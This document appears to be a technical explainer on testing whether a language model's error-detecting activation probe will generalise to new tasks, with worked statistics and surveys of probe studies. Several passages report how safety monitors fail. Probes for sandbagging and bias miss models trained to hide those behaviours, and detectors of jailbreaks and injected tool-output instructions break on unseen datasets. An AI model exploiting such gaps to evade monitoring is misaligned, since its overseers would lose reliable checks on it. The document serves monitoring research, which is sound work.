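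The answer also contains cues, such as its length. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), answer length predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.73 for two models on three question sets. Marking can also exaggerate this cue. ROUGE, a common automatic score that counts overlapping words, consistently gave failing scores to answers of more than 100 tokens, whether or not they were accurate. Other cues include low confidence in the output and words like "wait" or "let me check" in a model's written reasoning.

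### Shortcuts in published detectors

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports a shortcut in RAGTruth, a benchmark that combines three tasks. Models respond using supplied source material, and annotators mark any content that the source doesn't support. For Llama 2 7B, they found unsupported content in 86% of the responses that turned structured data into prose, 52% of the answers to questions and 46% of the summaries.

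A rule that flags every data-to-prose response and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.71. The leading detector, ReDeEP, scored 0.73, and a classifier like Azaria and Mitchell's scored 0.70. Within the three separate tasks, ReDeEP scored only 0.40, 0.58 and 0.64. It scored higher on the combined data because much of that score came from telling the tasks apart. This is easy to do from activations because the data-to-prose prompts contain JSON, a data format, and a linear probe identified those prompts perfectly.

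Dubanowska and colleagues then took the detectors trained on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. All five scored between 0.48 and 0.55. The shortcut can't fully explain these scores. Their linear probe had scored 0.64 to 0.69 within individual RAGTruth tasks, where knowing the task doesn't help, so it had also learned something else, and that didn't transfer to SQuAD either.

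Benchmarks that supply ready-made answers have a different flaw. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six benchmarks, four of which put the correct or hallucinated answer into the model's input. In HaluEval, ChatGPT wrote the answer pairs, and a measure of word overlap between the hallucinated and reference answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 with no access to the model. This measure needs the reference answer, so it can check the benchmark but couldn't serve as a detector. The paper's own probe, which uses changes in activations between upper layers, scored 0.96 on HaluEval with the supplied answers but 0.62 when the model wrote its own.

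Two supervised probes did pass these controls on HaluBench, a benchmark whose prompts contain no answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe and a logistic-regression version of Azaria and Mitchell's both scored 0.91 with Llama 3.3 70B, and both averaged 0.88 across twelve models. The paper gives two figures for the text baseline on HaluBench, 0.77 and about 0.50, so the probes' scores with Llama were at least 0.14 higher. Most of the methods that need no labels scored much lower than the probes. But on RAGTruth the same two probes scored 0.47 and 0.46, so passing the controls on one benchmark didn't guarantee a useful score on another.

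*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the most carefully controlled demonstration, using probes trained to detect harmful requests. The probes were over 98% accurate on new examples from their training datasets, and a simple classifier based on word counts was 84–100% accurate. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63–92% of the rewritten requests as harmful. When GPT-4o also rephrased these innocent requests, the probes correctly passed 83–100% of them.

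The probes also responded to vocabulary, flagging 40–80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. They caught only 0% to 43% of the harmful requests in two collections they hadn't seen in training. *The Illusion of Intent* reports an even more extreme result for similar probes. Deleting the most predictive words reversed their ranking, taking the AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10.

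*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* extends the finding to probes that monitor a model for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Removing the tokens that gave the behaviour away, such as instructions in the prompt or the model's stated reasoning, lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38. On models trained to sandbag or show bias without ever mentioning it, the probes scored 0.51 for sandbagging and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.89 and 0.74 on the unfiltered text. An error detector that relies on a model's stated doubts would likewise miss the mistakes about which the model expresses no doubt.

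### Train a classifier on the text alone

The first test takes almost no effort. The company trains a simple classifier on the words of its factual questions and answers, plus features such as answer length and question type. It uses the same labels and training-test split as for the probe.

If this classifier does about as well as the probe, the company should look at which features carry the most weight. If they are names of subjects or a particular question format, the probe would probably fail on word problems, which don't contain them. The probe may still use different cues, so the company should also add its score to the text classifier as an extra feature and check whether the classifier improves. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, a correctness probe had an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.77–0.78 for a classifier using eleven features of the text,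 a smaller lead than the 0.05 the study had required in advance. Adding the probe's score still improved the text classifier, so the probe had picked up something that the eleven features missed.

A wide lead over the text classifier is weak evidence that the probe will work on a new task. The probe may be using a cue too subtle for a simple classifier, or a genuine signal that exists only for factual recall. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, Seo and colleagues' probe scored 0.89 and the text-only classifier 0.83 when training and test questions covered the same subjects. When the subjects didn't overlap, the probe fell to 0.70 and the text-only classifier to 0.58. The probe's lead doubled, although its margin over chance fell by almost half.

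### Compare the probe with the model's confidence

The second baseline is the probability that the model gave to its own answer. Orgad and colleagues' comparison showed that a transferred probe may add nothing to this baseline. The company should try several versions of the baseline, because the choice affects the score. On HaluBench, the average log-probability of the response scored only 0.56, while a classifier trained on several statistics of the same probabilities scored 0.76.

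If the probe's AUROC is close to that of the best confidence score, and the two rank the answers in much the same order, the probe will probably work about as well on arithmetic as confidence does. Confidence may work quite well there, so this result doesn't predict that the probe will fail. It does suggest that the company could use the confidence score instead of the probe.

A probe's large lead over confidence is ambiguous, because the probe may be relying on the text of the questions. On ParaRel, Seo and colleagues also asked the model to answer in one word and used the probability of that word as a confidence score. This score was far behind the probe on familiar subjects, at 0.69 against 0.89, but slightly ahead on unfamiliar ones, at 0.73 against 0.70. (Confidence measured without the one-word instruction fell from 0.71 to 0.60, so confidence isn't always robust either.) The text-only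 classifier scored 0.83 on familiar subjects, also far ahead of confidence, which suggests that much of the probe's lead came from the questions. When the probe clearly beats both baselines, as on HaluBench, a shortcut in the text is less likely, but the company still learns nothing specific about arithmetic.

### Match answers on length and difficulty

Next, the company can hold a suspected cue constant and see whether the probe still works. To test length, it can sort the answers into bands of similar length and calculate the AUROC within each band. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) did this for a detector that reads a model's internal state. The AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 in every quarter of the length range, which suggests that length explains little of this detector's performance. The AUROC was lower for the longest tenth, at 0.87, but that group had only 31 examples and the margin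 of error was 0.08.

Difficulty is harder to measure, but the company can avoid measuring it. It can sample several answers to each question, keep the questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and compare only answers to the same question. The subject, format and difficulty are then identical for both answers in each pair, so the rule about obscure people would score exactly 0.5.

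An AUROC near 0.5 after matching is the clearest warning available at this stage. The probe was telling questions apart, or long answers from short ones, and it would work on arithmetic only if the same cue worked there. An AUROC that stays high after matching is less informative, because it rules out only the cues that the company matched.

Matching is impossible when a cue and the label coincide completely. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to distinguish three types of reasoning, with all the examples of each type drawn from a single benchmark. The probe was 100% accurate. They then subtracted from the activations everything a linear model could predict from the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%.

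Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the probe had detected only format. But this result was almost inevitable, because each type of reasoning came from its own benchmark, so subtracting the effect of the benchmark also subtracted the effect of the reasoning. Nobody can tell from such data whether the probe detected format or reasoning. The company would have the same problem if most of its wrong answers came from one dataset and most of its correct ones from another. It would need to collect both right and wrong answers from each dataset. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* used a similar two-by-two design on probes that supposedly detect whether a model is being tested, and found that they responded overwhelmingly to the layout of benchmark prompts.

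### Shuffle the labels

Researchers often retrain a probe on randomly shuffled labels. The probe can fit these labels on its training data, but it should score about 0.5 on held-out answers. If the real probe does no better than the shuffled ones, it has learned nothing usable and will fail on any task. If the shuffled probes score well above 0.5, the test is flawed.

Passing this test doesn't show whether a probe relies on a shortcut. Sahoo and colleagues' probe passed with a p-value below 0.0002, even though its labels were indistinguishable from the benchmark names. A shortcut is a real association between activations and labels, so shuffling destroys it along with any error signal.

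The test is more useful if the company shuffles labels only within groups that share the suspected cue. In the invented example, it would shuffle the labels of the 500 questions about obscure people among themselves, and do the same for the questions about famous people (using the training questions, which have the same mix). Answers about obscure people would still be labeled wrong 85% of the time, but the labels would no longer match individual answers. If a probe trained on these shuffled labels does as well on the real held-out labels as the original probe, the cue accounts for all of the original probe's performance.

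### Make small edits to the text

The last test changes the text and checks whether the probe's score changes as it should. Some edits, such as negation, reverse the correct verdict. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model and tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes trained on other topics were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts but only 37–41% accurate on their negations, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

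They point out that many properties coincide with truth in a simple dataset. A probe that detected "true and contains no negation", or "commonly believed", would have scored well on the original statements. To address this failure, *Truth is Universal* proposes a classifier that reaches 94% accuracy on simple true and false statements, so the difficulty with negation may be avoidable.

Other edits should not change the probe's output. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested their probe, which detects malicious prompts from the last token of the user's message. They added an average of 3.3 ordinary slips to each message, such as a neighbouring key or a full stop in place of a question mark. The probe's AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of malicious prompts it caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Changing the threshold couldn't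 fully repair the loss.

The cause was local, since a typo rotated the activation at that token by 43 to 56 degrees and most of the effect was gone about ten tokens later. Averaging the activations of the last 16 tokens reduced the loss from 12 percentage points to 0.9, but even with averaging the loss was 4.5 points when every second word contained a typo. A probe that fails this way reads from a fragile position, which the company can fix, and it may not have learned a shortcut.

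The probe's robustness to typos is equally weak evidence that it will transfer. When David and colleagues left whole datasets out of training, AUROC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92 before they added any typos. The company will learn more from edits that imitate the move to arithmetic. It could have the model explain its factual answers in several steps, or put the final answer on a separate line, then grade the new answers and test the probe on them. If a new layout makes AUROC collapse on familiar questions, the probe will probably fail on word problems, which change both the layout and the subject.

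A collapse in the probe's performance could mean that the probe relied on the old layout or that the activations carry a weaker signal. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) trained new probes on true and false statements that had been altered by adding typos, negating them, rearranging the words or translating them. The new probes also got worse as the text became less like the models' training data, in all four model families, so what the old probes had learned couldn't explain the decline. The company should therefore retrain its own probe on the edited answers. If performance recovers, the original probe relied on the old layout, and more varied training data may help. If it doesn't recover, the activations carry a weaker signal, and better training data may not be enough.

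### When a shortcut still works

A probe that has learned a cue other than error itself will keep working if that cue also accompanies errors on the new task. Length predicted errors on all three question sets in *The Illusion of Progress*, and it also does so on the very different task of interpreting chest X-rays. In *HalluCXR* (2026), length alone predicted hallucinated content with an AUROC of 0.843, and adding confidence and two other features raised this only to 0.858. Low confidence can carry over too. It predicted mathematics errors well for one of Orgad and colleagues' models, so a probe that had learned only low confidence might do well there.

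The company therefore needs to consider whether each cue will accompany errors in arithmetic. Obscure subjects almost certainly won't. Longer solutions could be wrong more often or less often, because length may reflect a hard problem or careful work. The company can check this without running its probe by counting the words in any public collection of arithmetic solutions already marked right or wrong, ideally from a similar model. If wrong solutions are shorter, a probe that relies on length will rank the answers backwards. If they are longer, the probe may reach a fairly high AUROC, but it will still miss short wrong answers.

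## Test the probe on task families left out of training

The checks on the factual data find only the cues that someone thought to look for. A more general check is to train a probe on all but one of several kinds of task, then test it on the kind left out. If the probe relies on a cue that doesn't carry over to that task, its score will be lower, even if no one has identified the cue.

For this test, the company needs marked answers to other kinds of tasks as well as factual questions. Public benchmarks supply questions and reference answers, but the company's own model has to generate the answers to be marked, because a probe works only on the model whose activations it was trained on.

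### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Suppose the company has marked answers from $K$ datasets. The leave-one-dataset-out test has four steps.

1. Set one dataset aside.
2. Train the probe on the other $K-1$ datasets, and use only those to choose the layer, the weight penalty, the rescaling of the inputs and the threshold.
3. Score the answers in the dataset set aside. Record the AUROC, and the true-positive and false-positive rates at the chosen threshold.
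4. Return that dataset to the pool, set the next one aside, and repeat until every dataset has had its turn.

This gives $K$ scores, each for a dataset that the probe had never seen. The company would then train its final probe on all $K$ datasets, so the test measures a recipe for building probes and not one particular probe. (If the company wants to keep its existing probe, it can skip the retraining and score every other dataset directly.)

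It is easy to get step 2 wrong by choosing the layer that does best on the left-out data, which makes the scores too high to serve as a forecast. Orgad and colleagues' grid has this problem. The training method also matters. Liu and colleagues compared logistic regression with a simpler probe whose direction is the difference between the average activations of the two classes. Logistic regression did better when the test tasks resembled the training tasks, and the simpler probe did slightly better on new types of task.

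The rates in step 3 are worth recording because a threshold often transfers worse than a ranking. *Beyond the Fold* (2026), a study of software that recognises facial movements, found this when it left out whole datasets and kept the threshold at 0.5. For one movement, the AUROC was above 0.92 on several left-out datasets, but the F1 score, which depends on the threshold, varied much more.

### Why a random split gives a higher score

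Many researchers instead pool their datasets, shuffle the answers and keep a random fifth for testing. Training and test answers then come from the same datasets, so a cue that works only within those datasets still raises the score. In RAGTruth, for example, recognising the type of task was enough for an AUROC of 0.71. The random split correctly estimates how the probe will do on more answers from the same mixture, but the company wants to know how it will do on a different task.

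Closely related questions inflate the score further when they appear in both the training and test sets. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested error detectors on ScientistQA, which contains several questions about each person. With Llama, a small neural network reading the model's activations scored 0.904 when a random split put questions about the same person in both sets, but only 0.765 when all questions about a person stayed in one set. Across three models and two versions of the dataset, the random split raised this detector's score by 0.14 to 0.22. A detector that works by deleting keywords from the question gained only 0.01 to 0.05, perhaps because it had less opportunity to memorise people. The two kinds of split also averaged over different numbers of test sets, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

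Duplicates shared between training and test data can give a probe a near-perfect score even when it has nothing meaningful to learn. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a control experiment in which this happened, with an AUROC close to 1.0. Averaging the activations over short or formulaic responses had produced identical or nearly identical vectors, and the random split had put copies on both sides. The remedy was to keep each cluster of copies on one side of the split. The company should therefore search for near-identical activations as well as near-identical questions.

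### Eighteen datasets of malicious prompts

The most detailed study of this problem, *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), tested probes that detect malicious prompts rather than errors. Fomin combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The prompts included plain harmful requests, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs, and ordinary harmless prompts. The probe was a logistic regression on the activation at the last token of the user's message. The leave-one-dataset-out test used 17 datasets because Fomin merged two that had the same system prompt.

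| Model | AUROC, random five-fold split | AUROC, datasets left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The official test sets for six of the datasets didn't reveal the problem either. The Llama probe scored 0.997 on them because their prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts. The random split also didn't show which model's probe would transfer best, since all four were nearly perfect on it.

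Results varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On the six left-out datasets that contained both malicious and harmless prompts, the Llama probe's AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994. The datasets on which the probe did poorly also changed with the model. When Fomin left InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in tool outputs, out of training, the probe caught 98.9% of the attacks with Llama 3.1 8B and none with Qwen 3.5 2B. David and colleagues also found that their probe lost accuracy in this test and that the results depended mainly on which dataset they left out.

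Fomin tested whether the probe could have relied on which dataset each prompt came from by training a second classifier to identify the dataset. Its accuracy was 96.6% using features from a sparse autoencoder and 89.1% using the raw activations, compared with 5.6% for guessing. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites each activation as a long list of features, most of them zero. The probe could therefore have used the dataset as a shortcut, but this result doesn't show whether it did.

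Datasets with only one class make the shortcut especially easy. Six of the 17 datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so recognising any of them gave away the label. They don't explain the whole gap, however. Across five of the mixed datasets, accuracy was still 12.5 percentage points lower when the dataset was absent from training. (Fomin excluded the sixth from that figure because 95% of its prompts were malicious.)

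Single-class datasets also distort the test. An AUROC needs both classes, so Fomin pooled the scores from all 17 rounds to obtain the 0.912. But each round has its own probe, and the scores of different probes may not be on the same scale. Telling datasets apart can also raise a probe's pooled AUROC. *Grounding Probes* (2026), a study of hallucination detectors, acknowledges that pooling inflates all its headline numbers. And since InjecAgent contains no harmless prompts, the complete failure with Qwen could mean that the probe's scores no longer separated the two classes, or only that the threshold was in the wrong place.

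The company can avoid most of these difficulties by using only datasets on which its model gives a fair number of both right and wrong answers, and by calculating the AUROC separately for each dataset. This is usually possible for errors, because there are few tasks on which a model gets every answer right or every answer wrong.

Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, had exact copies in another dataset. Contrary to Fomin's claim, leaving out a dataset doesn't eliminate this leakage, because the copies remain in the other datasets. Fomin also notes that removing the copies would probably widen the gap.

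### Finding features that depend on one dataset

Fomin also measured which features lose their weight when a dataset disappears from training. Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature $j$ in a probe trained on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is left out. The coefficient retention of the feature is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A value near 1 means the weight stays about the same whichever dataset is left out. A value near 0 means the weight depended on one dataset, and a negative value means leaving one out reversed its sign. One of Fomin's features looked useful because it fired much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, but it kept only 3% of its weight when one dataset was left out.

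Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts for Llama, and 22 of 50 for Gemma. The count is sensitive to the cut-off. For Llama, it falls to 7 at 0.3 and rises to 28 at 0.7.

Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut, because a regression can move weight between two features that carry the same information without changing its predictions much. Retention is more useful for understanding a probe than for repairing it. Deleting the 14 suspect features from the Llama probe lowered its average AUROC on the left-out mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866, because other features took their place. The company could measure retention in the text classifier it built earlier, whose features have plain meanings. If the weight on answer length changes sign when the trivia questions are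 left out, length is not a reliable cue for arithmetic.

The standard remedies did little. Fomin tried seven, six on Llama and one on Gemma:

| Remedy | Change on left-out datasets, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Training against a second network that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4, unstable between runs |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting datasets inversely to their size | −1.0 |
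| The same, with the square root of the size | −0.5 |
| Balancing categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Deleting low-retention features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

Of the fixes Fomin tried, removing the directions that identify the dataset did the most harm. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing, so the directions that identify datasets evidently overlap with those that identify malicious prompts. The effect of removing the dataset directions ranged from a gain of 21 points on one set of emails to a loss of 34 on InjecAgent. Fomin didn't try every setting, but a company that sees a large gap shouldn't count on a quick fix.

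The gap Fomin found may be a different size for error detectors. Errors depend on what the model does with a prompt, so the activations may carry a much weaker signal of them than of malicious content, which is in the prompt itself. The few comparable tests of error detectors are not encouraging. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) trained Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on three datasets at a time and tested it on a fourth. Its macro-F1, an average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers, was 74 on TriviaQA, 67 on HaluEval, 66 on Natural Questions and 56 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. TriviaQA and Natural Questions both consist of general factual questions, so when one was left out, the training data still included similar questions from the other.

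### Leaving out a whole family

A left-out dataset is less new to the probe than it seems if the training data includes a closely related dataset. The stricter test leaves out every dataset in a task family at once and is otherwise the same.

Two of the datasets in Fomin's data consisted of plain harmful requests. The probe classified 71% of these requests correctly when it had trained on the other dataset of the pair, and 45% when it had trained on neither. For the two other families of attack, leaving out the whole family lowered accuracy by only about a percentage point. The leave-one-dataset-out score was therefore much too high for plain harmful requests and nearly right for the other families, and the company couldn't have known which families it was right for without running both tests.

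Collins, Li and Nguyen (2026), in *Honest Fusion Evaluation for Cross-Domain Deepfake Detection*, show that leaving out the wrong unit can also make the wrong method look best. They compared ways of combining several detectors of faked video. When they left out one type of manipulation but kept other videos from the same dataset in training, a classifier trained on the detectors' combined features seemed to win by 2.6 percentage points, and the gain was significant in all 12 comparisons. When they left out whole families, the gain was not significant in any comparison.

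They defined a family by shared source material, so datasets that reused the same people or genuine footage belonged together. They still misplaced one dataset at first, and a later audit found it contained 48 genuine videos from another family. To group error-detection tasks into families, the company should look for shared questions, passages, prompt templates and marking rules. For instance, HaluEval's question-answering set takes its questions from HotpotQA.

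*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a convenient starting point, with 17 error-detection datasets in 13 groups. Six of the groups are forms of question answering, so the company should merge some of them. A reasonable set would have nine families: factual questions, multiple choice, questions about a passage, answers from retrieved documents, multilingual reading, summaries, code, tool calls, and mathematical and scientific reasoning. Other groupings are defensible, so it would be sensible to repeat the analysis with coarser and finer families. Collins and colleagues did this and reached the same conclusions each time.

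The labels also have to match the intended use. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) inserted wrong intermediate results into chains of arithmetic and trained probes to detect them. The AUROC was above 0.98 in all five model configurations. It changed by at most 0.003 when they kept all versions of a problem on the same side of the split, and stayed above 0.91 on types of error missing from training. But the probes scored between 0.47 and 0.53 at predicting whether the inserted error would make the final answer wrong. The first three results therefore don't show that the probes are a robust detector of wrong answers in arithmetic.

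### From left-out families to a forecast

Suppose the company puts mathematics to one side and runs the test on the other eight families, with these results.

| Left-out family | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 0.90 |
| Factual questions | 0.88 |
| Multilingual reading | 0.84 |
| Multiple choice | 0.81 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.78 |
| Summaries | 0.74 |
| Tool calls | 0.67 |
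| Code | 0.62 |

The mean is 0.78 and the standard deviation 0.10. A confidence interval for the mean would be of little use, since the company isn't going to deploy the probe on an average task. It needs a prediction interval, a range that should contain the score of one new family. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval is

$$\bar a \pm t_{K-1}\, s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{K}}$$

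where $\bar a$ is the mean, $s$ the standard deviation and $t_{K-1}$ the cut-off from Student's t distribution, about 2.36 for eight families. The margin is $2.36 \times 0.10 \times 1.06 = 0.25$, so the interval runs from 0.53 to 1.03, or in practice to the ceiling of 1. The company can say that the probe will probably beat chance on a new family, and not much more. If it needs an AUROC of at least 0.70, the same calculation gives about a 23% chance of falling short.

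An upper limit above 1 is a sign that the normal distribution fits badly near the maximum AUROC. Medical statisticians face the same problem when they test a diagnostic model in several populations and want to predict its performance in another. *External validation, update and development of prediction models for pre-eclampsia*, a plan for one such analysis, converts the AUROCs to the log-odds scale, $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, before combining them. With the company's eight scores, this method gives an interval from 0.46 to 0.95, so the probe could rank slightly worse than chance (0.5) on a new task family.

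The plan also separates real differences between task families from sampling noise. With 100 wrong and 100 correct answers per family, an AUROC of 0.78 has a standard error of about 0.03, and noise would account for only a tenth of the variance in the company's table. With 10 wrong and 90 correct answers, the standard error would be about 0.09, and most of the spread between families could be noise.

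Testing more families would narrow the interval only up to a point. If the standard deviation stayed at 0.10, the margin would be 0.36 with four families, 0.25 with eight and 0.21 with twenty, and it would never fall below about 0.20. The remaining margin comes from real variation between tasks, which testing on other tasks can't reduce. If a family's score is an average over several datasets, the true uncertainty is even larger, because the new task is a single dataset. For example, Fomin's two sets of harmful requests belong to the same family, but the probe trained without that family caught 91% of one and 43% of the other.

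A second method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, only that the new family is exchangeable with the $K$ tested ones, meaning that nothing known in advance makes it more or less likely than the others to score low. Each of the $K+1$ families then has the same chance of being the worst, so the new one scores below all the tested ones with probability at most $1/(K+1)$. With eight tested families, the chance that arithmetic scores below 0.62 is at most one in nine, or 11%. The company would need to test 19 families to lower this bound to 5%.

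The 5% figure is an average over repetitions of the whole exercise, including the choice of families, so the chance may not be 5% for the particular minimum the company observed. The bound is also slightly approximate, because the final probe trains on one more family than the tested probes did. Testing one fixed probe on families that are all new to it avoids this second problem.

Nineteen families is a lot, but it is feasible. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 28 in *Telling FIBS* to train probes that detect statements a model believes to be false. But they built about two-thirds of these by adding a follow-up question, such as whether the assistant had answered accurately, to an existing dataset. A probe's results on families built the same way may be correlated, in which case 28 families provide less evidence about a really different task than the formula suggests.

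### When the new task is unlike the others

Whether the new task is exchangeable with the tested families depends on how the company chose it. If the company had drawn arithmetic at random from a list of possible uses, assuming exchangeability would be reasonable. But it is proposing arithmetic because it has never used the probe there, and a task picked for being new may well differ more from the tested families than those families differ from one another.

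Ying and colleagues' probes transferred well among five kinds of true and false statement. But probes trained on sycophantic lies failed on those five, and probes trained on the reversed-expectation data ranked the statements in them backwards. A forecast based on transfer among the five would have missed both failures, because the sycophancy and reversed-expectation datasets involve something other than a plain false statement and so were not exchangeable with the rest.

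The company can test the assumption by forecasting from the families that most resemble one another and checking the forecast against the others. The top five rows of its table all involve answering questions, and they have a mean of 0.84 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The prediction interval from those five runs from 0.69 to 0.99, and both tool calls (0.67) and code (0.62) fall below it. So a forecast from question answering would have been too high for tasks in which the model has to carry out an exact procedure. Strictly, the company should retrain the five probes without the other families before making this comparison.

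Arithmetic word problems are more like code than trivia, because in both, one wrong step spoils the result. The average of the two lowest scores, about 0.65, is therefore a better guess for arithmetic than 0.78, though two families are too few to estimate how far off it might be. The company should decide which families arithmetic resembles before it sees any arithmetic scores. Otherwise it will be tempted to choose the families that fit those scores.

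For this task the company can do better than a forecast from the other eight families, because the mathematics family it held out includes two public sets of word problems, GSM8K and SVAMP. It can run its model on them, mark the answers automatically and score them with a probe trained without any mathematics. If the AUROC is 0.58, that result should outweigh any forecast from the other families. A strong model may get too few of these problems wrong to give a stable AUROC, and the company would then need harder ones. The company's own problems may also differ from the public ones in wording and layout, and these scores may not hold if the developers later update the model.

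## Find out what domain adaptation theory can guarantee

A forecast from other task families is reliable only to the extent that those families resemble arithmetic. The company can learn more about arithmetic itself by running its model on a few thousand word problems and storing the activations, without marking any answers. Domain adaptation, a branch of learning theory, covers this situation, where someone has labelled data from a source task and unlabelled data from a target task, and wants an upper limit on a classifier's error on the target.

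Such a limit would be worth more than a forecast, since it would hold even if arithmetic turned out to be unlike everything the company had tested. Unfortunately, for a probe that moves between tasks as different as trivia and arithmetic, the classic limit comes out above 100%. A newer one is tighter, but it depends on an assumption that nobody seems to have tested for language-model probes. (In what follows, "error" means the share of answers that a probe misclassifies at its threshold, so it says nothing directly about AUROC.)

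### The classic bound and its proof

The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of all classifiers of some type, here every linear probe with every possible threshold. Write $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ for the error of probe $h$ on the source and target tasks, and $\varepsilon_S(h,h')$ and $\varepsilon_T(h,h')$ for the share of answers on which two probes disagree. Then

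$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda$$

where

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} = 2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\left|\varepsilon_S(h,h')-\varepsilon_T(h,h')\right|, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\left[\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_T(h)\right]$$

The company already knows the source error, which is 0.15.

The middle term, the HΔH-divergence, measures how differently the two tasks' activations are distributed. Two linear probes disagree about the activations that lie between their boundaries. That region may contain a larger share of the arithmetic activations than of the factual ones, or the reverse. The divergence is twice the largest such difference in shares over all pairs of probes, so it runs from 0 to 2. It depends only on where the activations lie, not on which answers were right.

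The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single linear probe achieves on both tasks. If the best such probe misclassifies 12% of factual answers and 8% of arithmetic answers, λ is 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20.

The proof takes three steps. Let $h^*$ be the probe that achieves λ. Whenever $h$ is wrong about a target answer, either $h^*$ is wrong about it too or the two probes disagree, so

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h,h^*)$$

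By the definition of the divergence, the disagreement between two probes can't grow by more than half of $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ from source to target:

$$\varepsilon_T(h,h^*) \le \varepsilon_S(h,h^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$$

And on the source task, the probes disagree only where at least one of them is wrong:

$$\varepsilon_S(h,h^*) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$$

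Substituting each line into the one before gives the bound, because $\varepsilon_S(h^*)+\varepsilon_T(h^*)$ is λ. Nobody has to find $h^*$ for the proof to work.

### The company can't calculate λ

Finding the value of λ requires knowing how well $h^*$ does on arithmetic, which takes arithmetic answers marked correct or incorrect. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately wouldn't need to adapt a source classifier.

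They treated λ as negligible in their experiments, which classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. That was reasonable, because a classifier that relies on words of praise should work for both books and kitchenware. There is no equally obvious reason to expect a small λ for model errors. The joint probes of Azizian and colleagues and of Ying and colleagues did nearly as well as native probes, which suggests that λ is sometimes small, but both groups had labels from every task.

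A small λ can also be misleading. The company's model gets 10% of word problems wrong, so a rule that never flags an arithmetic answer has an error of only 0.10. If the two tasks lie far enough apart, one linear probe can treat factual answers as the company's probe does and pass every arithmetic answer. Its combined error is 0.15 + 0.10, so λ is at most 0.25 even if the arithmetic activations carry no information about errors. Similarly, a guarantee of at most 20% error on arithmetic would not show that the probe catches any wrong answers, because a probe that flags nothing would also meet it.

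### The company's bound is above 1

To estimate the divergence, the company can train a linear classifier to tell factual activations from arithmetic ones, using equal numbers of each, and measure its error on held-out activations. The proxy A-distance converts this error into a distance:

$$\hat d_A = 2\,(1 - 2 \times \text{error of the domain classifier})$$

*Understanding Cross-Domain Adaptation in Low-Resource Topic Modeling* (2025) states the same formula for the best possible domain classifier. The distance is 0 if that classifier can only guess (an error of 0.5) and 2 if it is perfect.

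Suppose the company's domain classifier has an error of 2%. The proxy A-distance is 2 × (1 − 0.04) = 1.92, and the bound becomes

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le 0.15 + 0.96 + \lambda = 1.11 + \lambda$$

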